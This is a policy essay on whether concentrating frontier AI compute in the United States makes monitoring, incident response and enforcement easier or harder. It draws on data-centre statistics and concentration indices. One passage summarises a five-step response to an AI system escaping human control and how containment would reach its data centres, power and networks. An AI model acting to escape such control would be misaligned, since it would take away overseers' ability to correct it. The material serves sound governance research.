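# Does concentrating frontier AI computing in one country make oversight easier or harder?

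## What is being concentrated and what oversight has to do

AI oversight means monitoring how companies build and use AI systems, responding when something goes wrong, and enforcing safety rules. For the strongest systems, oversight depends heavily on hardware, because training and running them takes huge numbers of specialized chips. Most of those chips are in the United States, many of them in a few very large data centers. This gives the US government a lot of power over these systems and leaves every other government dependent on how it acts. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more, partly because they use "concentration" to mean several different things.

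### Compute and the buildings that hold it

Compute, in AI policy, means the capacity of specialized chips to train and run AI models. Of the three technical inputs to AI (compute, data and algorithms), only compute is tied to a physical location. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) based their case for regulating AI through its hardware on this physical difference.

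An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, chips process text, images and other data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's outputs. During inference, chips use the finished model's weights to calculate answers to users' questions. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but answers add up over many millions of users, and Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, divide their compute differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Many chips can do both jobs, so a data center that serves customers this month could train a new model next month,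 and an inspector who only counted chips would not notice.

The usual unit for a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent, which converts chips of different makes into multiples of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. On 16-bit numbers (half precision), the chip is rated at about 990 trillion. These are data-sheet ratings, and chips run slower in real work.

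An H100-equivalent measures speed. The size of a training run is a total, which developers count in FLOP, single floating-point operations. To get from one to the other, multiply speed by time. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents and keeps them at 40 percent of their 8-bit rating. Together they perform

100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second,

and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days. That total was the level above which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made companies report a training run to the government. For scale, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

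Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, that run AI hardware and have the same operator or hardware owner. The buildings contain racks of servers, which hold the AI chips, ordinary processors, memory and the network equipment that lets thousands of chips work on one problem. The site also has cooling units, backup generators (usually diesel) and, nearly always, a substation that connects it to the grid. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that all the computing equipment together draws about 1.7 times as much power as the AI chips alone, and that cooling and other losses add another 20 to 40 percent at peak. Building and equipping a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

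### Four kinds of concentration

Jurisdictional concentration means that most compute is in one country, regardless of how many sites it occupies. Site concentration means that most compute is at a few sites, whether in one country or several. Ownership concentration means that a few companies own most compute, regardless of where it is located. Chip supply concentration concerns an earlier stage, the making of the chips, and is extreme. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia-designed chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute.

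These kinds of concentration can vary independently. If ten companies of equal size each had one data center in the same country, jurisdictional concentration would be total, but no company would own more than a tenth of the compute. If a single company had ten equal data centers in ten countries, ownership would be totally concentrated, but no government would have more than a tenth of the compute on its soil. Both cases involve ten sites, and in both, every chip could come from the same factory.

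Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But the companies that own chips are not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor. The deal changed which company decided what the chips would do but not who owned them, so a regulator relying on even a perfect register of owners would have been looking at the wrong company.

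A government's authority can also extend across borders through the companies that own and operate data centers. International law lets a state claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and also over its nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total investment value. They could not identify an operator for another 36 percent of the value, so the American share may well be higher. If one company operated in ten countries, its home government might therefore have a legal claim in all ten. Such a claim doesn't guarantee control because, as Richardson and colleagues point out, a government's ability to compel anything depends on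 its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

### Measuring it

The simplest measure of concentration is the largest holder's share. If one country has 60 percent of the compute, its government can oversee that share without another government's agreement. The measure doesn't show how the other 40 percent is divided.

The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use for markets, takes in every holder. Square each holder's share and add up the squares:

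H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' market shares. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, uses whole percentages, so four firms with 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent score 2,600 out of a possible 10,000. With shares written as fractions, the same market scores 0.26 and a monopoly scores 1. The scale from 0 to 1 is easier to read here.

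Suppose the leading country has 60 percent of the compute. If one other country has the remaining 40 percent, H is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If four countries have 10 percent each, H is 0.36 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.40. The largest share is the same in both cases, but only in the first does a second country have enough compute to race the leader. H is also the same whether that second country is an ally or an enemy.

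One can calculate H over countries, sites or owners, and the results may be largely unrelated. Each row below describes an imaginary world whose compute is divided into equal parts.

| Invented arrangement | H by country | H by site | H by owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, one site each, all in one country | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One company with a site in each of ten countries | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
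| Ten companies with their chips in one shared campus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Two companies with two sites each, in four countries | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

As long as no site straddles a border, the country figure can never be lower than the site figure, because adding two sites' shares before squaring gives (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab, which is more than a² + b². If all compute is at one site, it is also in one country, but a country can hold all the world's compute at a hundred scattered sites.

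### What oversight has to do

To monitor AI computing, an authority first has to know where the large collections of chips are, then who controls them and what work they are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the task in two. Inspectors must check that the declared uses are true and within the rules, for example that a model came from the stated code and data and that its safety test results are genuine. They must also check that the declaration is complete, with no unexplained computing time at known data centers and no unreported data centers.

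A well-informed cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95 percent of the time but a hidden data center only 30 percent of the time, the cheater will hide a data center, and the system as a whole will catch such cheaters only about 30 percent of the time.

To do all this, an authority needs the power to demand records and enter buildings, and probably to attach instruments. Methods for showing an inspector what kind of work a set of chips is doing, known as chip-use verification, are immature. Baker and colleagues expected the versions that rely on chip features or attached devices to remain open to circumvention until much more research succeeds. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They argue that access can often substitute for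 technology, so inspectors who can enter the data center need fewer sophisticated devices.

Incident response must be fast. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out five steps for responding to a system that escapes human control: detect the problem, verify it, contain it, remove the threat, and recover. The order matters because an operator who switches everything back on before removing the threat has to start again. Containment targets the data centers, networks and power that the system needs to run. An authority must therefore know which model is involved, where its copies are running and whom to call, and it must be able to get chips switched off or disconnected at any hour. If the model's developer doesn't own the chips, the authority may need help from both companies, since the developer understands the model but the owner controls the hardware.

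Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would coordinate emergency containment, investigate with access to the system, and could then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Software can fail much faster than that. Gruetzemacher thinks some failures could happen too fast for people to decide how to respond, and wants automatic cut-offs in place beforehand, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. The World Internet Conference, in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), reviewed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

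Enforcement begins once an authority knows that someone has broken a rule. The authority needs to know who is responsible and have evidence that will stand up before a court or another government. It also needs an effective penalty, such as a fine, a ban on selling the model, a halt to chip deliveries or a shutdown. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) note in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that authorities cannot inspect or shut down hardware they cannot find, so any gap in monitoring is also a gap in enforcement. Different kinds of concentration matter for different penalties, since a fine depends on whether courts can reach the company and a shutdown on whether police can reach the building.

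Different bodies can do different parts of this. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies compliance and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and those states decide how to respond.

### Regulators at home, states abroad

So far, "the authority" could be a national regulator checking companies or one state checking another. These two kinds of oversight share many tools, but their politics are very different, and concentration may make one easier and the other harder.

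In its own country, a regulator can rely on courts and police to enforce its powers. If a company refuses entry, the regulator can get a warrant. If nearly all compute is in that country, the regulator can do its whole job under one set of laws, without a foreign government's permission.

States cannot use a warrant to inspect one another, so inspectors get in only if the host agrees, and hosts worry about what visitors will take away. Baker and colleagues stress that AI data centers are full of things worth stealing, from model weights to training methods, and that arms control has historically depended on inspections that do not give such secrets away. The party under inspection may also be the host government itself, either answering for the companies on its territory or running its own project. In that case, the regulator who was well placed to check the companies works for the party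 being inspected.

Suppose country A holds 90 percent of the world's compute and country B holds 5 percent. B has fewer places to monitor than if the compute were spread over ten countries, and it has one agreement to negotiate where it might have needed ten. But concentration also leaves B with almost nothing to offer A in return for access, and little it can do if A refuses. It isn't obvious whether having less to monitor and negotiate outweighs the loss of bargaining power.

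The question is whether monitoring, incident response and enforcement work better or worse when a larger share of frontier compute is located in one country, assuming the total amount of compute, the number of sites, the owners and the source of the chips stay the same. A second question is whether the answer differs between that country's own regulators and everybody else.

One view is that concentrating compute in one country makes oversight easier, because a single government can monitor and regulate nearly all of it under one body of law. Another is that concentration invites political capture, in which the industry or the host government controls the oversight system that should check it. A third is that compute should be gathered into a few sites that inspectors can watch, but that those sites should be spread over several countries so that no one government controls them all.

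## Where the largest AI data centers are and what decides where they go

About 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (counting the chips China makes itself), and the other 18 percent elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records in October 2026 and published them in *Geopolitics of AI*.

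The Herfindahl index for countries follows directly:

0.72² + 0.10² = 0.518 + 0.010 ≈ 0.53

The index is probably close to 0.53, and nearly all of it comes from the American share. The exact figure depends on how the remaining 18 percent is divided. If many countries share it, the squares of their shares add almost nothing. If one country had all of it, the index would rise by 0.18² ≈ 0.03, to 0.56. That is unlikely, because such a country would be ahead of China, and Epoch AI puts the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

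### What customs records can and can't show

Customs records show a shipment's value and product code but not its computing power. They also undercount the chips entering a country. According to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, the United States reported importing $40 billion of chips of all kinds in 2023, about 3 percent of world imports, and made roughly 10 percent of the world's chips at home. Together, these account for about half of the chips the country uses. Many of the others arrive inside servers, phones and cars, which are recorded under their own product codes.

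AI chips also tend to travel inside servers or on circuit boards, so an estimate of AI trade has to use the customs codes for those products. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* adds up trade under three such codes, with the warning that they include ordinary computers and miss some AI equipment. Exporters and importers classify the same goods differently. For July 2025, American customs recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the code for processing units, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports to the United States under that code. Across all three codes the totals were close, at $12.9 billion and $13.3 billion. The records therefore seem to measure the total amount of equipment traded fairly well but identify its type poorly. Smuggled chips, many of which go to China, don't appear under their real destination.

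Location, like ownership, doesn't determine who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the systems it covers are available remotely, so a company in Osaka can rent chips in Ohio. The count also includes far more than frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to run smaller companies' models or to choose the posts and advertisements people see on social media.

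### The five largest sites

At the end of November 2026, the five largest known AI data centers were all in the United States, each in a different state and with a different owner. The compute and power figures below are from Epoch AI. Power figures give the capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling.

| Site | State | Owner | Users in June 2026 | H100-equivalents | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
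| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Together they have about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. These are estimates, mostly from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects the true size of a record-holding site to be within a factor of 1.3 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time, so the order of the last three could easily be different. The order also depends on whether sites are ranked by power or compute. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has less compute, because Amazon equipped it with its own Trainium2 chips, which do fewer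 operations per watt than the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

The five sites' share of the world's AI computing can be estimated by comparing their 4.85 million H100-equivalents with total chip sales. Chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth over the following year at 2.6-fold, which makes about 31 million by mid-2026. At the same pace, sales would have reached about 37 million by the end of August. If chips take three months to go into service, those 37 million were running at the end of November, and the five sites had about 13 percent of them. If chips go into service immediately, the share is nearer 10 percent.

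So the five largest sites hold about an eighth of the world's AI compute, and Colossus 2 alone has about 4 percent. Nobody has published the size of every site, but one can still put a ceiling on the Herfindahl index for sites. The squared shares of the five add up to about 0.004. The rest contribute most if they are as large as possible, which means as large as Fairwater Atlanta, with 2.1 percent each:

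0.004 + 0.87 × 0.021 ≈ 0.022

The figure for sites assumes that no larger site has escaped notice. The five largest owners hold 71 percent of the compute, with Google at about 25 percent and Meta at about 10. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle split the other 36 points equally, which gives the lowest possible result, the index for owners is 0.12. The index is therefore about 0.53 for countries, at least 0.12 for owners and at most 0.02 for sites, so by this measure compute is extremely concentrated in one country but barely concentrated at individual sites.

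Individual developers' computing is more concentrated than the industry's as a whole. About 500,000 of Anthropic's H100-equivalents were at New Carlisle at the end of 2025, out of a total that Epoch AI estimates at a million or more. About 550,000 of xAI's 600,000 to 700,000 were at its two Memphis sites. A regulator could have learned most of what xAI was training by looking in Memphis, but would have had to check many sites to learn what every developer was training.

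The sites in the United States are clustered. Of the 99 data centers in Epoch AI's survey, 15 are in Texas and seven each are in Ohio and Virginia, followed by Nebraska and Iowa with four each. Developers have looked for big power lines, power plants and fiber networks, and many of the new sites are in the Midwest and the South. The largest sites outside the country are much smaller. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute, about 7 percent as much as Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

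### Why speed matters more than cheap power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, uses a financial model to test whether data centers go where electricity is cheap or taxes are low. The model places a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in each of ten countries and projects its revenues and costs over twelve years. The inputs include chips, construction, electricity, staff, taxes and the time the data center takes to open.

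Time turned out to matter most. The authors call it time to power, meaning how long a project takes to get from approval to running chips. For an American site worth about $10 billion over its life, these are their estimates of what different setbacks would cost:

| Setback | Loss of life cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
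| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, mostly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month once it is full. Most of that revenue is postponed rather than lost, but money received later is worth less. As a rough check, at an interest rate of just under 6 percent, receiving the whole $10 billion one year late would also cost about $550 million. Money already spent on buildings earns nothing in the meantime. If the owner develops AI models, a late data center can also delay a model and drive customers to competitors.

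Cheap land and labor have a limited effect on where data centers are built because about 80 percent of the upfront cost is computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. Electricity costs are less than 5 percent of revenue in the model's baseline.

Typical build times range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States to 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In most of the other countries, construction takes two to three years. These figures exclude early planning and land permits, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the first phase of Abilene running in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying the land to open a smaller site in Mumbai.

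The main cause of delay is the grid. A large AI data center can use as much electricity as a city, and most grids have little to spare. In the United States, new power sources that connected to the grid in 2023 had waited five years on average, compared with less than two years in the early 2000s. Large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage, take more than two years to arrive. Developers avoid the wait for the grid by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, which can save a year or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without on-site power, American build times would be closer to Germany's. But on-site generation works best up to a few hundred megawatts, and one of the largest turbine makers is sold out through 2028.

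The United States ranks second in the model, behind the United Arab Emirates. It would rank first if its projects were built nine months faster, but fifth if they took a year longer, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. India would move from fifth to second if its projects were built a year faster.

A one-year delay lowers a site's value by 5.5 percent, which is enough to drop the United States three places, so the leading countries must be very close in value. The Emirates lead the United States by only 3.5 percent, and a 5 percent rise in revenue would add about 8.5 percent to a site's value. Returns this similar should lead investors to spread out much more, so the model can't explain why one country has 72 percent of the world's AI compute.

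Factors the model leaves out are probably part of the explanation. The companies with the money and the customers are American and began building at home, and US export controls limit where they can send their best chips. The model is also for a 100-megawatt site, less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2, and the paper describes its broad trends as more reliable than any single number. The model is better evidence about where the next ordinary data center might go than about where the largest ones are.

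### What could spread compute out

Compute could spread quickly, because most of it is new. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips delivered during that year make up about 62 percent of the stock at the end of it. The American share of the stock could fall from 72 to 60 percent in that time without any existing chips being moved, but the American share of new deliveries would have to fall to about 53 percent, which would be a drastic change.

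#### Opposition at home

Phillips-Robins and colleagues list political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules among the tightening constraints on data centers in the United States. Opponents object to the land and energy that data centers use, and to the air pollution from gas turbines. In the model, opposition does damage mainly by delaying projects, but judging by its numbers, opposition could also do damage by ending state tax incentives. If a backlash ended those incentives and delayed projects by half a year, developers would lose at least as much as they would from a full year's delay, enough to put the United States behind several other countries.

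Most opposition is local, however, and a developer who loses in one county can try the next. The fifty states have different rules on power generation and taxes, so a developer refused in one state is likely to try another before looking abroad. Such opposition moves compute around the country without reducing the national share. It could also increase site concentration, because developers with few places willing to accept them have a reason to build as much as they can in each.

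#### Projects abroad

The largest firm project outside the United States and China is Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 250,000 H100-equivalents by December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028, which would make it one of the largest sites in the world. But if the world's stock of AI computing keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 135 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and Stargate UAE would be about 1.5 percent of it. It would take a dozen projects of this size to change the national shares much.

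The timing is also in doubt. The war with Iran, in which a drone hit an Amazon data center, has raised costs across the Gulf. By one estimate Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of $100 million in war insurance coverage rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million. In their model, a short war that delays Emirati projects by six months would lower returns there to 1.7 percent below American returns. In a long war, with a year's delay and higher building and insurance costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

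Elsewhere the projects are smaller or further off. Epoch AI expected one campus in Johor, Malaysia, to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026 and another in Sines, Portugal, to reach 470,000 a year later. Its database of chip clusters also lists gigawatt-scale plans in France, India and South Korea for 2027 and 2028. Plans on this scale often fall behind schedule, including in the United States. The June projections put Meta's Prometheus at a million H100-equivalents by October 2026, but it had 770,000 at the end of November.

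#### Governments that want their own

Many governments want AI computing capacity within their borders regardless of cost. A country that rents it from abroad can lose access in a crisis or when the provider finds a better use for the chips, and it can't stockpile computing capacity the way it stockpiles oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add military secrecy, tax revenue and a say in international rules as reasons.

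So far this demand has led mainly to announcements. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a plan for large computing clusters across the European Union. The Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips that same month and was running about 100,000 of them by December, when the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. A year after the expressions of interest came in, construction of the gigafactories had still not begun. All of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less compute than the New Carlisle site.

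Richardson and colleagues found that American companies often run the AI data centers built outside the United States. Computing could therefore become more evenly divided among countries while the same companies still controlled it.

#### Training across several campuses

Developers build huge sites partly because training is easier when all the chips are close together. In the usual method, groups of chips work through different parts of the data and combine their corrections to the model's weights after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, stored in two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 2 terabytes, and a link that carries one terabit a second needs 16 seconds to move it. If separate sites exchanged corrections over such a link after every step, expensive chips would stand idle much of the time. The sites could exchange corrections every hundred steps instead, but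 their copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, which can make the training less effective.

In June 2026, Epoch AI described training a model across several campuses as uncommon, though developers had shown that it works below frontier scale. If this becomes routine, the largest training runs will no longer need the largest sites, and computing could become less concentrated in a few places. It could still stay within one country, since the campuses could all be in the United States, for example in Georgia and Wisconsin. Splitting a training run between countries is, if anything, harder than splitting it within one, because data takes longer to travel over long links and a second government has to agree.

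#### Orbit

Some companies also want to put AI chips in orbit, where solar power is plentiful and there are no neighbors to object. Epoch AI's June 2026 projections, which run into 2028, include no data centers in space. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, so a satellite on the American register would still count toward the American share of compute, although inspectors could not visit it.

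### Whether concentration is rising

The concentration of AI computing by country rose steeply until 2025 and now seems to have leveled off. American dominance is recent, according to Federal Reserve figures drawn from Epoch AI's database of large clusters. In April 2021 China had 48 percent of the recorded capacity and the United States had 31 percent. By January 2022 they were about level, at 37 and 38 percent. By July 2025 the United States had 69 percent and China had 18 percent. Between January 2022 and July 2025, the Herfindahl index of concentration across countries rose from about 0.3 to about 0.5.

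The database covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and its Chinese figures are a lower bound. These gaps affect the estimated size of the American share more than the finding that it rose. Even if China's true capacity was twice the recorded figure throughout, the American share still rose from 28 to 58 percent.

The shares have not clearly changed since then. Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters in May 2025 and 72 percent in October 2026, and China's at 15 percent and then 10 percent. But the earlier estimate came from known clusters and the later one from customs records. The Federal Reserve's figures, which use much the same cluster data, put the American share at only about 66 percent for May 2025. The three-point drop in Epoch AI's estimates is not evidence of a decline, because the choice of method can change the result by nine points.

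In the Federal Reserve's data on existing and planned clusters, the American share of capacity falls from 87 percent at the end of 2026 to 54 percent at the end of 2030. These figures leave out China for lack of information. Most of the drop depends on one project, the second phase of a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Capacity outside the United States and the European Union triples between 2029 and 2030, and the increase is almost exactly the size of Epoch AI's entry for that phase. Without it, the American share in 2030 would be 73 percent. However, the American total appears to include an equally large Meta campus that Epoch AI lists as a rumor and rates unlikely. Without both projects, the American share would be 58 percent. All of these plans date from July 2025 or earlier, and projects without a date count toward 2030.

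The American share could fall after 2027, but that depends on a few enormous unfinished projects. China's own chips are unlikely to cause the fall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. If the American share does fall, the countries most likely to gain are those that buy American chips, often for data centers that American companies operate or rent.

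The concentration of AI compute at individual sites is low and has no clear trend. The record for compute at one site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, but the world's stock has grown nearly as fast, roughly tripling in 2025. The record's growth rate is also uncertain. When Epoch AI simulated the errors in its data, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months, more slowly than compute because chips have improved.

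Concentration depends on the largest site's share of the world's AI compute. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle had about 470,000 of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide, or 3 percent. Colossus 2 now has about 4 percent, a difference well within the error of the estimates. The largest site's share will probably fall during 2027, because Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of that year, while the world's stock keeps growing. If the stock continues to grow 2.6-fold a year, Colossus 2 will have about 2 percent by the autumn. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana could then become the largest site in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 3.5 percent of the compute running by then.

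## The case that one jurisdiction makes oversight easier

About 72 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so the US government can apply one set of rules to most of the world's supply without asking any other government. People who think this makes oversight easier argue that AI hardware is unusually easy to find, count and withhold, and that a state has more power over things on its own territory than over things elsewhere.

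### Why regulators look to hardware

The claim about hardware comes largely from Sastry and colleagues, who identify four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in a large building that needs a lot of power and cooling. The owner needs permits and a power allocation, and satellites can photograph the site. Sastry and colleagues accept that a determined owner could hide chips underground or inside another industrial plant. They also point out that finding a data center doesn't reveal which models are in it.

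Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone can easily copy it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is also measurable. An official can count chips, look up their speed and memory, and work out how long a cluster would need to train a model of a given size, but can't measure a research team's skill that way. Finally, few companies can supply the hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so these chips come from a handful of factories, where a regulator could start counting them.

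These properties matter most during training. One copy of a finished model runs on comparatively little hardware, and the developer or a thief can spread copies widely. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that rules on how models are used can't prevent the worst harms on their own, and that authorities also need to oversee development, while the model still depends on a large cluster. Their suggestions include requiring cloud companies to report large training runs, keeping a register of AI chips, and limiting networking so that no one can join small groups of chips into a large one.

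None of this requires the chips to be in one country. An official in Portugal could count the chips at Sines as easily as one in Texas could count those at Abilene. But if compute were spread out, a register of the world's chips would need many governments to take part. Today, Congress could create an American register by ordinary legislation, and it would cover 72 percent of them.

### What territory adds

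International law gives states more freedom to make rules about conduct abroad than to enforce them there. A state can claim authority over its own companies abroad and, as Richardson and colleagues explain, over foreign conduct that has substantial effects on its territory. But in the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Congress could forbid an American company to train a certain model in Norway, but US marshals could not force their way into a Norwegian data center to stop the training.

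A government needs no treaty to oversee data centers on its own territory. If its law gives it the authority, it can enter a data center, copy records, attach instruments, seize servers or order the power company to disconnect the site. It can also require operators to register, as Norway does, and to give basic details of their capacity and workloads.

Concentration also leaves developers with fewer ways to avoid strict rules. If ten countries had equal amounts of compute, a developer that disliked one country's safety tests could rent chips in another, and governments might keep their rules loose to attract business. Today a developer leaving the United States would have to compete for the 28 percent of compute located elsewhere, more than a third of which is in China. Building a new data center instead would take two to three years in most countries.

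A simple calculation shows how much the number of host countries could matter. Suppose ten countries host frontier compute, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of adopting a certain safety rule. The chance that all ten adopt it is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

compared with 0.9 if there is only one host. These figures are invented, and real governments influence one another. The comparison also assumes that the rule is useless unless every host adopts it. That may be true of a ban on an extremely dangerous kind of training, because one country without the ban would be enough to defeat it. It isn't true of incident reporting, which does some good wherever it exists. For rules like that, ten hosts would almost certainly provide some coverage, while a single host would have a 10 percent chance of providing none.

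### Which countries can govern through compute

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, was an early attempt to work out which governments have this kind of power. In October 2023 they listed the cloud regions of six large providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of connected data centers in one area, and customers choose which region their work runs in. For each region, they recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent. They also interviewed five researchers, three people who worked for cloud companies and two who worked in policy.

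They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of those regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. Newer chips were available in fewer places. Only nine regions offered the H100, then Nvidia's most powerful chip, with eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

By these counts, the Herfindahl index of concentration across countries is 0.13 for regions with any of the chips, 0.19 for regions with the A100, which came out in 2020, and 0.80 for regions with the H100. The last figure means little by itself because it covers only nine regions, but the increase across the three groups suggests that the chips most useful for frontier training were also the most concentrated.

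Lehdonvirta and colleagues inferred that countries fall into three groups. Seventeen countries, including the United States and China, had A100 or H100 chips and could intervene in training, for instance by requiring an audit of a developer's code and data before a run. The researchers call these mostly rich countries the Compute North. Another 13, the Compute South, had only the older V100. They could decide which finished models ran on local hardware but had little influence over how developers trained them. All other countries had no public cloud chips for AI and would depend on rules made elsewhere.

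The census is now out of date, and it was always a rough measure. A region with a few hundred old chips counted as much as one with tens of thousands of new ones, which is why China ranked above the United States. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters such as Meta's. The researchers' interviews suggested that American regions generally had more chips of any given type than other regions, so a count of chips would probably have shown more concentration.

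A host country can also gain power over foreign developers, according to the interviews. Training doesn't need to happen near users, so a developer in Nairobi can train its model in Ohio with little loss of performance. The training run is then under American jurisdiction, even if the developer has no office in the United States. Distance does delay answers to users' questions, so companies have a reason to keep some chips near their customers.

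Lehdonvirta and colleagues mention sources of power other than location, such as the United States' authority over developers and the European Union's control of a market developers care about. They see compute as a possible tool for governments that have neither advantage. But most such governments have very little frontier compute, so the governments best able to use territorial power tend to be those that already have other sources of power.

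### The US attempt to fix where chips go

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that regulates exports, issued the AI Diffusion rule in an attempt to control where AI compute is located. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would ensure "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries."

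The best-known limits applied to companies from the United States and certain allied countries that wanted a single authorization to build data centers around the world. Such a company had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States. A company that wanted to put the full 25 percent outside the allied group would have needed at least four countries, since three could hold only 21 percent.

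Buyers in most other countries needed licenses, which BIS would normally approve until the country reached a fixed allocation and refuse after that. Small orders and sales to the closest allies were exempt. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models, starting with those trained on 10²⁶ operations or more, unless anyone could download the weights.

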